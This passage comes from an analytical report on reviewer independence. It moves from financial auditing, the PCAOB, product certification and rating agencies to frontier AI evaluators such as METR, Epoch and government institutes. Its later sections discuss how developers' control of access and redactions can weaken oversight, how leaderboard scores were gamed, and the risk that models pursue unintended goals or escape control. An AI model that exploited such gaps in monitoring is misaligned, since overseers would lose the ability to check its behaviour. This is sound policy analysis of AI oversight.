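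Andersen also had an internal check, a group of specialists who advised its auditors on hard accounting questions. One of them, Carl Bass, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron could not choose Andersen's specialists, but it complained about Bass, and in early 2001 Andersen stopped him from advising on Enron.

Outside review was no better. Large American accounting firms used to review one another's quality controls, and Deloitte gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a clean report a few weeks after Enron went bankrupt. A firm that expects a rival to review it in turn has a reason to be lenient.

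In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had shredded Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and nearly closed. Most of its roughly 85,000 employees had never worked on Enron.

### How the PCAOB inspects an audit

The new agency was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, or PCAOB. The SEC appoints its five members. Public companies and brokerage firms fund it through a compulsory fee, so it does not depend on the auditors it inspects. The same law barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit. It also made independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, though the company still pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, similar to the PCAOB.

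The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they have more than 100 public clients, and smaller ones at least every three years. *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) covers parts of 64 KPMG audits. Inspectors picked 48 because they thought the risk of error was high and 12 at random, and a special team chose the other four to look at current topics. In eight audits, all from the high-risk group, the board concluded that KPMG had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

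The inspectors looked for audits that were likely to have problems, so the resulting 13 percent deficiency rate does not mean that 13 percent of all KPMG's audits were bad. A deficiency also does not mean that a company's accounts were wrong, and none of the eight led to a restatement.

In Gujarat, a second team remeasured the same chimney, whereas the PCAOB's inspectors mostly read the auditor's files and cannot question the company's managers or open its books. They can therefore catch an auditor that skipped a test, but they may miss a fraud that the auditor missed.

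Investors see only part of the inspection results. The board's public reports identify audited companies only as "Issuer A" and so on, and by law the board must keep its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls secret unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months. This gives the firm a reason to fix the problems quickly, but it also prevents investors from using those criticisms to compare firms.

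### Whether inspected auditors improve

Some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms on their territory. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) studies foreign companies listed in the United States and compares auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also manipulated their earnings less.

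The two groups of auditors had looked alike before inspections began, so the difference probably did not arise because better firms happened to work in countries that allowed inspection. The effect also appeared in countries that already had their own audit regulator. But governments were not randomly assigned to refuse inspection, so this is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment.

The benefit seems to reach clients the PCAOB has no authority over. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) covers companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used PCAOB-registered auditors. Their audit quality improved after the auditor's first inspection.

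DeFond and Lennox (2015) found in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* that inspections improved audits of companies' financial controls, because auditors corrected the faults that inspectors found. There were good reasons to expect less improvement. The paper points out that an auditor that works harder and reports more weaknesses may have to charge more and annoy its client, which raises the risk of dismissal.

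*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) used differences in when inspections reached companies to study how investors responded. Share prices reacted more strongly to earnings surprises once the new regime covered a company, which suggests that investors trusted reported earnings more.

Investors also use the inspection reports when they can work out which companies' audits were inspected. When an audit firm has only a few public clients, they can often guess. *Market-Based Incentives Audit Quality* (Acito, Amel-Zadeh and colleagues) found that the share prices of these identifiable companies rose after a clean inspection and fell after a bad one. Naming the companies might therefore give clients of the largest audit firms a reason to care about inspections too, though it could unfairly hurt a company whose accounts were correct.

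### Better audits or a softer inspector

Deficiency rates at the biggest audit firms have fallen steeply, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
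| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for the fall. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, is more suspicious in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). He calculates that chance is very unlikely to explain the fall, and that the earlier trend would have brought the four largest firms' combined rate to between 14 and 17 percent in 2025, instead of 8 percent. The board dated all four reports the same day in 2025 but spread the dates over nine weeks in 2026, which he thinks could mean that some firms persuaded the board to drop findings.

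In May 2025 Republicans on a House committee advanced a plan to abolish the PCAOB, but the Senate's parliamentarian struck it out, and in July the board's chair resigned at the request of the SEC's chair, according to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025). The SEC then appointed a mostly new board led by a retired EY partner. It cut the chair's pay by 52 percent and the other members' by 42 percent, as Ho (2026) reports in *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts*. Penalties against auditors fell by half in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026), although the board had settled most of that year's cases before the old chair left.

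Kramer admits that his explanation is speculative, and there is some evidence against it. His trend starts near a peak. The four firms' combined rate was only 12 percent in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*, so 8 percent is less extraordinary than it looks. A shift toward lower-risk audits does not explain KPMG's figures either, since the inspectors chose the same number of high-risk and random audits there in 2024 and 2025. The PCAOB still found faults in two-thirds of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025, as Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports. It had therefore not become lenient with every firm, though it may still have favored the biggest ones.

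The old inspectors may also have been too strict. In Thomson Reuters' *Former PCAOB board member calls for sweeping reforms to audit regulator*, Christina Ho, the former board member, argues that inspectors marked audits as deficient even when the auditor had reached the right conclusion by other means. She points out that deficiency rates rose while companies were having to correct their accounts less often. If she is right, some of the recent fall corrects for that strictness. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections secret.

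The PCAOB is still operating. In November 2026 it created five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*) and approved a $350 million budget for 2027, which the SEC must still approve (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

### Changing the auditor every few years

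When a company is required to rotate auditors, the new auditor is a kind of inspector, since it looks at accounts that someone else approved. Rotation also limits how much an auditor can lose by annoying a client. If an audit earns $1 million a year in profit, an auditor that could keep the client for another 20 years has $20 million at stake, while one that must leave in two years has $2 million at stake. Rotation does much less to limit the potential loss for a newly hired auditor with ten years ahead of it, which has $10 million at stake.

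American law requires a new lead partner on an audit every five years but lets the firm stay. The PCAOB's chair remarked that EY has audited Coca-Cola for 100 years, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB chairman Logothetis plans overhaul of audit inspections to protect investors*. In 2011 the PCAOB raised the idea of requiring companies to change audit firms, but it dropped the idea after the House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid such a rule. The EU has required listed companies to change firms since 2016, generally after ten years, though countries can allow up to 20 if the company puts the audit out to tender.

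The evidence for rotating audit partners is better than the evidence for rotating audit firms. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used unusual data from China showing how often auditors made companies correct their draft accounts. Corrections were more common in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner may have expected a successor to look closely, and the successor had no old decisions to defend.

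Italy has required companies to change audit firms since 1975. Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that new firms there worked longer hours in their first year but charged about 16 percent less than normal, and recovered the discount later. The quality of reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. A new firm has to learn the business while trying to please a client it has just won. Gujarat's pollution auditors also could not stay with a plant for more than three years, and their reports were still unreliable.

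### When a patient sues the certifier

An inspector can check only a sample of a reviewer's verdicts, but anyone harmed by a bad one has a reason to sue. Whether they can win depends on what the law requires of the reviewer.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. Hundreds of thousands of women had received its implants by the time French officials discovered this in 2010. EU law had required PIP to hire a government-approved certifier, and PIP chose TÜV Rheinland in 1997.

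TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. Before the visits, PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone and doctored the records. TÜV Rheinland did not test any implants or examine PIP's purchase records, which could have shown that the company was buying too little medical-grade gel.

A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then rejected her claim. The EU ruling gave certifiers an incentive to look less closely, because they would then be less likely to find evidence that obliged them to act.

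Later rulings were harder on certifiers. In 2020 the same German court held, in a case brought by a health insurer, that certifiers can in principle owe damages to patients, and it sent the case back to a lower court. French courts changed position several times before a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland has always said, correctly, that PIP deceived it too, but people expect inspections to detect deception.

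By 2021 the fraud had been public for 11 years. In the meantime, an EU regulation had required all certifiers to make a surprise visit to such manufacturers at least once every five years. Lawsuits can compensate victims, but a rule like this changes how certifiers work more quickly.

Damages are also hard to set at the right level. Suppose an honest reviewer mistakenly passes one dangerous product in every 1,000 reviews, and each mistake costs victims $50 million. If the law made the reviewer pay for every mistake, it would expect to pay $50,000 per review, so it would have to charge more than that or stop working. If it owed damages only when it had been careless, it could charge less, but a court would have to decide years later how careful it had been. Langenbucher describes a long dispute among legal scholars over these two rules. Some who favour payment for every mistake would cap the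 damages.

### The week the rating agencies refused

Rating agencies showed in 2010 that a reviewer can sometimes decline liability and keep the business. Under American securities law, a company that quotes an expert in a prospectus, the document it gives to investors, needs the expert's written consent. Investors can then sue the expert if the statement is false. Auditors accept this liability, but an SEC rule had exempted the recognised rating agencies.

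The Dodd-Frank Act abolished the exemption in July 2010. The big agencies immediately refused to let issuers quote their ratings. This blocked sales of asset-backed securities, because another SEC rule required their prospectuses to disclose ratings. On 22 July the SEC told Ford's finance company that it would take no action if the company left the ratings out. The permission was to last six months, but in November the SEC extended it indefinitely.

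The agencies went on rating the securities, and investors could read the ratings elsewhere. The threat failed because all the main agencies refused together and the SEC was unwilling to let the market stop. Auditors cannot refuse so easily, since the law requires a company to include audited accounts.

Other parts of Dodd-Frank made it easier to sue the agencies. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) found no sign that the law had made corporate bond ratings more accurate. Ratings became lower, more of the warnings proved false, and downgrades gave investors less information. A reviewer that fears lawsuits can protect itself by judging everyone harshly, which is no more informative than passing everyone.

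The agencies did eventually pay settlements over their mortgage ratings. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to the federal government and a group of states, about five times its 2006 revenue from rating mortgage securities and CDOs. Moody's agreed to pay almost $864 million in 2017. These sums are large, but for them to deter an agency in 2006, it would have had to foresee them about a decade ahead.

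### Kosher food

Food companies pay to have their products certified as kosher, meaning that they comply with Jewish dietary law. Buyers cannot taste whether a product complies, so in theory this market should be full of worthless seals. A century ago it was, and the American kosher meat trade was notorious for fraud, price-fixing and even murder.

Timothy Lytton explains in *Kosher* (2013) how private agencies reversed this. More than 300 certifiers now serve over 12 million Americans who buy food because it is certified kosher. A few large agencies, led by the Orthodox Union, do most of the industrial certification. They employ the inspectors, so factory owners no longer pay them directly, although the companies still pay the agencies.

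Only 8 percent of these customers, about a million people, are religious Jews, but they read labels, ask their rabbis which seals to trust, and report products that look wrong. If a certifier loses their trust, its seal loses most of its value, because less observant shoppers and food companies follow the religious customers' choices. A small group of attentive buyers can therefore protect many inattentive ones, provided both groups look for the same seals.

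Certifiers also watch one another, because modern food has many ingredients. Suppose a small agency certifies a factory that makes an emulsifier, and the factory sells it to 50 food companies that a larger agency certifies. If the larger agency decides that the small one is lax, it can refuse to accept the emulsifier. The factory could lose 50 customers at once, so it has a reason to pay for a strict certifier. Shopping for a certifier usually favors lenient ones, but here a lenient seal is worth less to the factory.

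Lytton also considers the certifiers' shared religious mission important. Many certifiers would regard misleading an observant Jew as a sin as well as a business mistake, and rivals who share a purpose can agree on standards while competing for clients.

Most certification markets lack at least one of these conditions. The people living in Grenfell Tower did not choose its cladding, so they could not have rejected a seal they distrusted. A carbon offset buyer may prefer a lenient auditor, because the credits are cheaper. Buyers who do want a strict certifier still need to know which certifiers are lax, and someone with influence over the seller must be ready to refuse the lax certifiers' seals.

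Kosher certification still fails sometimes. In 2013 a private investigator filmed suspicious deliveries that the certifier of a Los Angeles kosher butcher had missed, and the certifier withdrew its approval just before Passover. Lytton's evidence comes from history and interviews, and repeat inspections like those in Gujarat would give a better estimate of how often the seals are wrong.

### Who inspects the inspectors

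An inspector is also a reviewer, and the firms it inspects have good reasons to win it over. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019, partly because senior people at the firm had obtained secret lists of audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. The lists came from PCAOB staff, some of whom KPMG had hired. KPMG used the lists to improve its files before the inspectors arrived. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which supervised the certifiers in the Grenfell case, failed in a different way, by not looking closely enough.

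Putting a supervisor above the inspector only moves the problem up a level. The SEC supervises the PCAOB, and a 2010 Supreme Court ruling lets it remove the board's members at will. Daniel Goelzer, a founding member of the board, told Ho that it has since become customary to replace the board when political control of the SEC changes. This makes the board answerable to an elected government but also gives the audit firms one more place to lobby.

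An audit firm can also challenge a finding before the board and then before the SEC, while an investor who thinks the board was too lenient has no similar appeal. The law firm King & Spalding told audit firms in *Challenging PCAOB Inspection Findings* (July 2026) that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings successfully. It also suggested that they ask the SEC to have the board remove any trace of a rejected finding from its public report.

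Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to address this in *Tripartism* (1991). A public interest group, such as a union or a consumer organisation, would see all the information the regulator has, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to take the firm to court. A captured regulator could still decide to do nothing, but it could no longer prevent the group from acting.

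Suppose a firm has a 30 percent chance of winning over its inspector and an independent 30 percent chance of winning over the group. Its chance of winning over both is 9 percent. The benefit of having both checks shrinks if they tend to fail together, for example because the firm funds the group or the same government chooses both.

Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that public interest groups can be captured too. They proposed keeping the position contestable, so that a rival group could replace one that had become too friendly with the firm. Union members, for example, can vote out a weak safety representative. This requires members who pay attention, as kosher buyers do, and groups with enough money and expertise to understand the information they receive.

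American workplace safety law contains a partial version of this arrangement. A workers' representative can accompany the government inspector and object if the employer gets too long to fix a hazard. David Weil (1991) found that unionised workplaces were more likely to be inspected, and that inspectors examined them more closely and imposed higher penalties. This is what Ayres and Braithwaite would predict, though unions may organise the more dangerous workplaces to begin with.

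The PCAOB has been moving the other way. It dropped a planned requirement that the largest audit firms appoint outsiders to check their quality controls after the firms objected, although its own Investor Advisory Group wanted to keep it (Thomson Reuters, *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*). In August 2026 it was also planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Investors could advise the board but could not see draft findings or appeal a decision to drop one.

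Giving them those rights would have a drawback. Audit firms may be franker with an inspector that keeps their quality problems secret for a year, and the studies of inspection suggest that it does much of its good by getting faults fixed. A smaller step would be to let a few investor representatives read the draft and final reports in confidence, and allow them to say publicly how many of the draft's findings were missing from the final version.

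## Dependence on access: today's AI evaluators

The PCAOB can inspect an accounting firm without the firm's consent. Most organisations that test frontier AI models have no such right. They must ask the developer for access, then ask again a few months later for the next model.

### Who tests the models and who pays them

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that the main organisations testing frontier models for safety together employed only a few hundred people. The British government's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year of public money, and its American counterpart had much less. METR had 21 to 50 employees, and Apollo Research, which mainly tests whether models deceive people, had 15 to 20. Staff of METR and Apollo helped write the survey, partly from their own experience, so it is well informed about evaluators' working conditions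 but not neutral.

METR began as a project of the non-profit Alignment Research Center and became independent in December 2023. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. According to METR's *Updates*, donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR now does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI developers. In an earlier post, its founder, Barnes, wrote that it was open to such gifts if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding.

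METR does accept large amounts of free computing credit to run the companies' models. A developer could withdraw this credit at any time, though METR has $71 million in new funding commitments and could presumably buy some of its own.

By contrast, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be "fairly compensated for their work", as reviewers are in older industries. There is a good case for this, since donors can lose interest, and it is odd for charities to cover a cost that very rich companies create. But payment by the companies being evaluated brings back the auditee-pays problem.

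Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies AI progress and builds benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), takes money from both donors and AI companies. Its largest donor, the foundation Coefficient Giving, has given it about $48 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch has worked under contract for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It charges at least as much as industry consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidise its clients.

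Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that they would gain value in a future where its work matters most. One bad test result would barely affect a diversified portfolio, but American rules bar accountants from owning shares in the companies they audit.

Some donors have similar interests. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of his giving, has supported both Epoch and METR. Tallinn has also campaigned for limits on AI development, so his money seems unlikely to make an evaluator more lenient. A donor's shareholdings and opinions can conflict, and a list of donors does not show which has more influence.

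People also move between developers and evaluators. Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR, and Jade Leung worked there before becoming the British institute's chief technology officer. Evaluators need staff who know how developers build models, and few people learn that anywhere else. KPMG's use of former PCAOB staff shows the danger when people move the other way, from an overseer to a firm it oversees.

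### How access can work like a fee

Outside evaluation is voluntary for AI developers, except those that have signed an EU code of practice, which commits them to outside testing if they can find a qualified evaluator. The developer and the evaluator negotiate a confidential contract that sets what the evaluator may test, for how long, and what it may publish. Regulators and the public usually do not see the terms.

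Brundage and colleagues describe the access evaluators had up to January 2026. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks with a model before its release, and often had only days. They usually had the same kind of access as a paying customer, without seeing the model's internal workings or training data. Companies limited how many requests evaluators could send, and sometimes updated the model partway through the tests.

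Many of these limits are probably ordinary inconveniences, but they affect what an evaluator can find. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 2,000 runs. An evaluator has a 22 percent chance of seeing it in 500 runs and a 92 percent chance in 5,000. A developer can therefore get a cleaner report by allowing less testing, even if the evaluator is honest and the developer has nothing particular to hide.

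The evaluator also has to think about access to the next model. Suppose donors give it $20 million a year, mainly because it can test unreleased models from four developers. It publishes a harsh report, one developer cuts off its access, and donors who now find it less useful withdraw $4 million. The report has cost it as much as losing a $4 million client would, although no developer ever paid it.

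Losing access differs from losing a fee because an evaluator's donors may admire a harsh report and give more, whereas a rating agency that loses a bank's business gets nothing in return for its honesty. The pressure to soften reports therefore depends heavily on whether donors mostly value access or candour, and a donor-funded evaluator can withstand losing access better than a commercial one can.

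Developers also take a risk when they throw out a respected evaluator, because if people find out, the company looks as if it is hiding something. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human permission. The companies gave it access to their best internal models, including the models' written reasoning, which went well beyond the usual practice that Brundage and colleagues had described. But according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could withdraw silently before it approved the use of its non-public information.

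METR gave each participant a private report while the company could still withdraw. A company that disliked its report could have left without readers ever knowing it had taken part. This is the same problem as an issuer hiding a bad credit rating. If five companies had joined and the worst one had left, the published report would have covered only the four better ones.

METR wrote that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

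Readers may have lost little from this, since any careful reviewer would drop a claim it couldn't defend. But a reviewer who applies that test only to unflattering claims will end up with a flattering report. S&P's analysts risked the same bias when they looked for errors only in models that failed a deal. METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final text.

Conditions were worse a few years earlier. METR's team tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude before their release, and some people later called this work an audit. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* rejects that description because the team worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and was not formally expected to influence the release.

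Developers have legitimate reasons to want some control. An evaluator with deep access could leak trade secrets or information that helps criminals, and METR had two security incidents in 2026, although it believes no sensitive information was exposed. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body funded by the largest developers, supports outside assessments to confirm safety claims and add expertise, but only "where appropriate", which its members decide.

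In response, eight organisations, including METR, the RAND Corporation and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside assessments. When a developer offers poor terms, an evaluator can cite the standard instead of arguing alone.

The standard is voluntary, so a developer that dislikes it can look for an evaluator that does not follow it. Evaluators would also gain less from refusing together than the rating agencies did in 2010, because in most places AI developers can still release a model without an outside evaluation. METR offered its silent exit two months after helping to found the forum.

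### Who paid for FrontierMath

A firm's control over what an evaluator may say can matter as much as its control over access. In November 2024 Epoch published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped create. Epoch kept most of the problems secret so that models could not learn the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2 percent.

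Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Some of the mathematicians had not known this when they contributed. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the time o3 launched, and he thought it should have negotiated harder.

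OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician said that he personally believed OpenAI's score. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it scored about 10 percent. The gap does not prove cheating, because OpenAI had used more computing power in its own test, the released model was a different version, and the set of problems had changed.

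Epoch also withheld the solutions to about 50 problems from OpenAI, which gives it an easy way to check whether a model has learned the answers. If a model solves 25 percent of the problems whose answers OpenAI has and 24 percent of the others, it probably did not learn the answers. If it solves only 8 percent of the others, the higher score is suspect. This check resembles the repeat readings in Gujarat and does not depend on trusting the sponsor.

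Epoch now publishes a list of its larger clients and says it will disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry. The list includes two more FrontierMath contracts with OpenAI in 2026, one of them for an audit of the benchmark's data. The dispute therefore changed Epoch's disclosures more than its choice of clients. Disclosing OpenAI's payments at least lets readers ask what the company received in return.

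### Private tests on a public ranking

Chatbot Arena, now a commercial site, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. Developers care a great deal about the ranking. The public vote makes it hard for the site's owners to favour a client directly, but they still decide who may test models privately, how often each model appears, and who gets the resulting data.

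In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that these decisions favoured a few large developers. The site let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. This is a form of shopping for a favourable review, in which the company varies the model rather than the reviewer.

Luck alone can make it worthwhile to test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and random variation in the votes typically moves a score by 10 points either way. The highest score will be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model and got scores 17 points apart.

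They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the votes, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received about 30 percent. In their experiment, training a small model partly on data from the site roughly doubled its success on a test built from similar questions. The model did not improve on a general knowledge test, so it had probably learned mainly the voters' tastes.

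The site's operators, then called LMArena, replied that the paper contained factual errors. They said any developer could test models privately, their policy had been public for more than a year, and testing helped developers learn which version people preferred. They also argued that any advantage gained by luck would shrink as new votes came in after release.

The last point is right about luck. If a version scored 20 points too high by chance, thousands of new votes would bring it down. But new votes do not remove the advantage of a company that has more data on what voters like. A simpler problem had appeared in April 2025, when a version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place, while the version people could download ranked around thirtieth. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer and changed its own rules.

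Both sides had interests in the argument. Several of the paper's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same ranking. LMArena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, was becoming a company. In May 2025 it raised $100 million from investors led by Andreessen Horowitz and the university's investment office. Andreessen Horowitz also owned shares in OpenAI and other developers on the ranking. Later that year LMArena began selling evaluations to developers, so the firms on its public ranking are now also its customers.

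### What METR has published about Anthropic

The best evidence against capture is that METR has often criticised the companies that give it access. It has published vulnerabilities its staff found in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. In May 2026 it reported that an Anthropic risk report had not adequately supported its conclusion about AI automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR published both its original review and an updated one, which anticipated changes Anthropic was going to make to the report.

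Its reviews in the autumn were more significant, because the companies' powers over them differed:

| Assessment | What companies could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Leave silently, or redact their own non-public information | METR noted redactions only if it thought them highly relevant |
| Misalignment at Anthropic, 20 October | Veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes |
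| Speed of AI research at Anthropic, 5 November | Redact non-public information, though METR could say so | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

The October review concerned Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

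METR's reviewers had read a private version of Anthropic's report. It included examples, left out of the public version, that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have come away with too favourable an impression, which METR could correct because it had access to the private one.

A captured evaluator would be unlikely to write such a review, and Anthropic chose not to block it. However, Anthropic's veto makes the review harder to interpret, because the public sees only the reviews that a company with a veto is willing to allow. This one criticised Anthropic's evidence but supported its main conclusion, which may have made it easier to accept.

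The terms improved in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's. A month earlier, Anthropic had promised stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord that includes a similar pledge. According to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026), the six-person team has company hardware and office space, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of its analysis.

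METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the benefits and limits of the better terms. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, saying it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed, as far as it could, the kinds of important evidence it had and had not been able to discuss.

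Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a detailed account of how a company uses AI to speed up its research would help its rivals do the same. But outsiders cannot check it, and a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason. METR's power to disclose that redactions happened is therefore valuable, because a reader who knows that most of the best evidence is missing will treat the conclusion as METR's judgement instead of something they can verify.

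In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the speedup had plausibly exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but a reader might have taken it to mean 1.3.

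The number mattered because Anthropic uses thresholds to decide when it needs stronger precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. The essay also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

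Gyges wrote in September, before METR had the new terms, and the later reviews are evidence that METR can still criticise Anthropic. But his point about authority stands. Although Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial test, but the operational test is harder to meet for a team that works in Anthropic's offices, on its hardware and with access it granted.

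Anthropic is also working with Accenture as an evaluator. Accenture is a very large consulting firm and could survive losing Anthropic's goodwill. But it partners with Anthropic to sell services based on Anthropic's models, and Andersen's consulting work for Enron is a reason to be wary of combining evaluation with other business.

Better access does not solve every problem either. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Other accountants would know how to repeat a financial auditor's check of a company's cash, but when an evaluator says that the risk of losing control is low, readers have to trust its judgement. Cotra argues that the field cannot develop safety standards that way. Companies should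 publish the evidence so that many researchers can argue about what it means.

This would also make any one evaluator less important. An evaluator with exclusive access has a protected position, as an established rating agency does, and might come to prefer that everyone need its opinion. METR has not argued for that, and one of its best-known researchers is arguing for the opposite.

### Governments as evaluators

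A government institute does not need a developer's money, and most developers would hesitate to refuse it access. The British and American institutes tested some OpenAI and Anthropic models before release, with deeper access than most private evaluators had at the time. The British institute is also a donor to METR, a private evaluator.

But governments want things from AI developers too. They may want a domestic champion and want foreign models to look unsafe. The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, started in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government dropped the word "safety" from its name in 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In 2025 it reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek were less capable and less secure than American ones. This was probably true, but it was also what the administration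 wanted to hear.

In November 2026 the Associated Press, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), describes the centre as an independent division of the department and says the arrangement raised concerns about its independence.

A reporting line is not evidence that anyone has changed a test result, and a White House that has to respond to AI incidents has a legitimate reason to want to hear quickly from the people who understand the models. An informal line is still worse than a formal one. If an official uses the normal chain of command to order the centre to delay a finding, there will probably be a record. An informal conversation may leave none, and the centre's staff may start to anticipate what the White House wants without being asked.

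Publishing test results would be the simplest protection. Brundage and colleagues found that governments rarely published reports on their tests, and that the British institute published more than most. If the American centre softened a result, outsiders would have a good chance of noticing only if another institute had tested the same model and published its results.

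## Audits of algorithms that the law already requires

Frontier AI developers mostly decide whether outsiders may test their models, but two laws already require outside audits of other kinds of algorithm. New York City has required yearly audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The European Union requires them for the largest online platforms, which published their first audit reports in late 2024.

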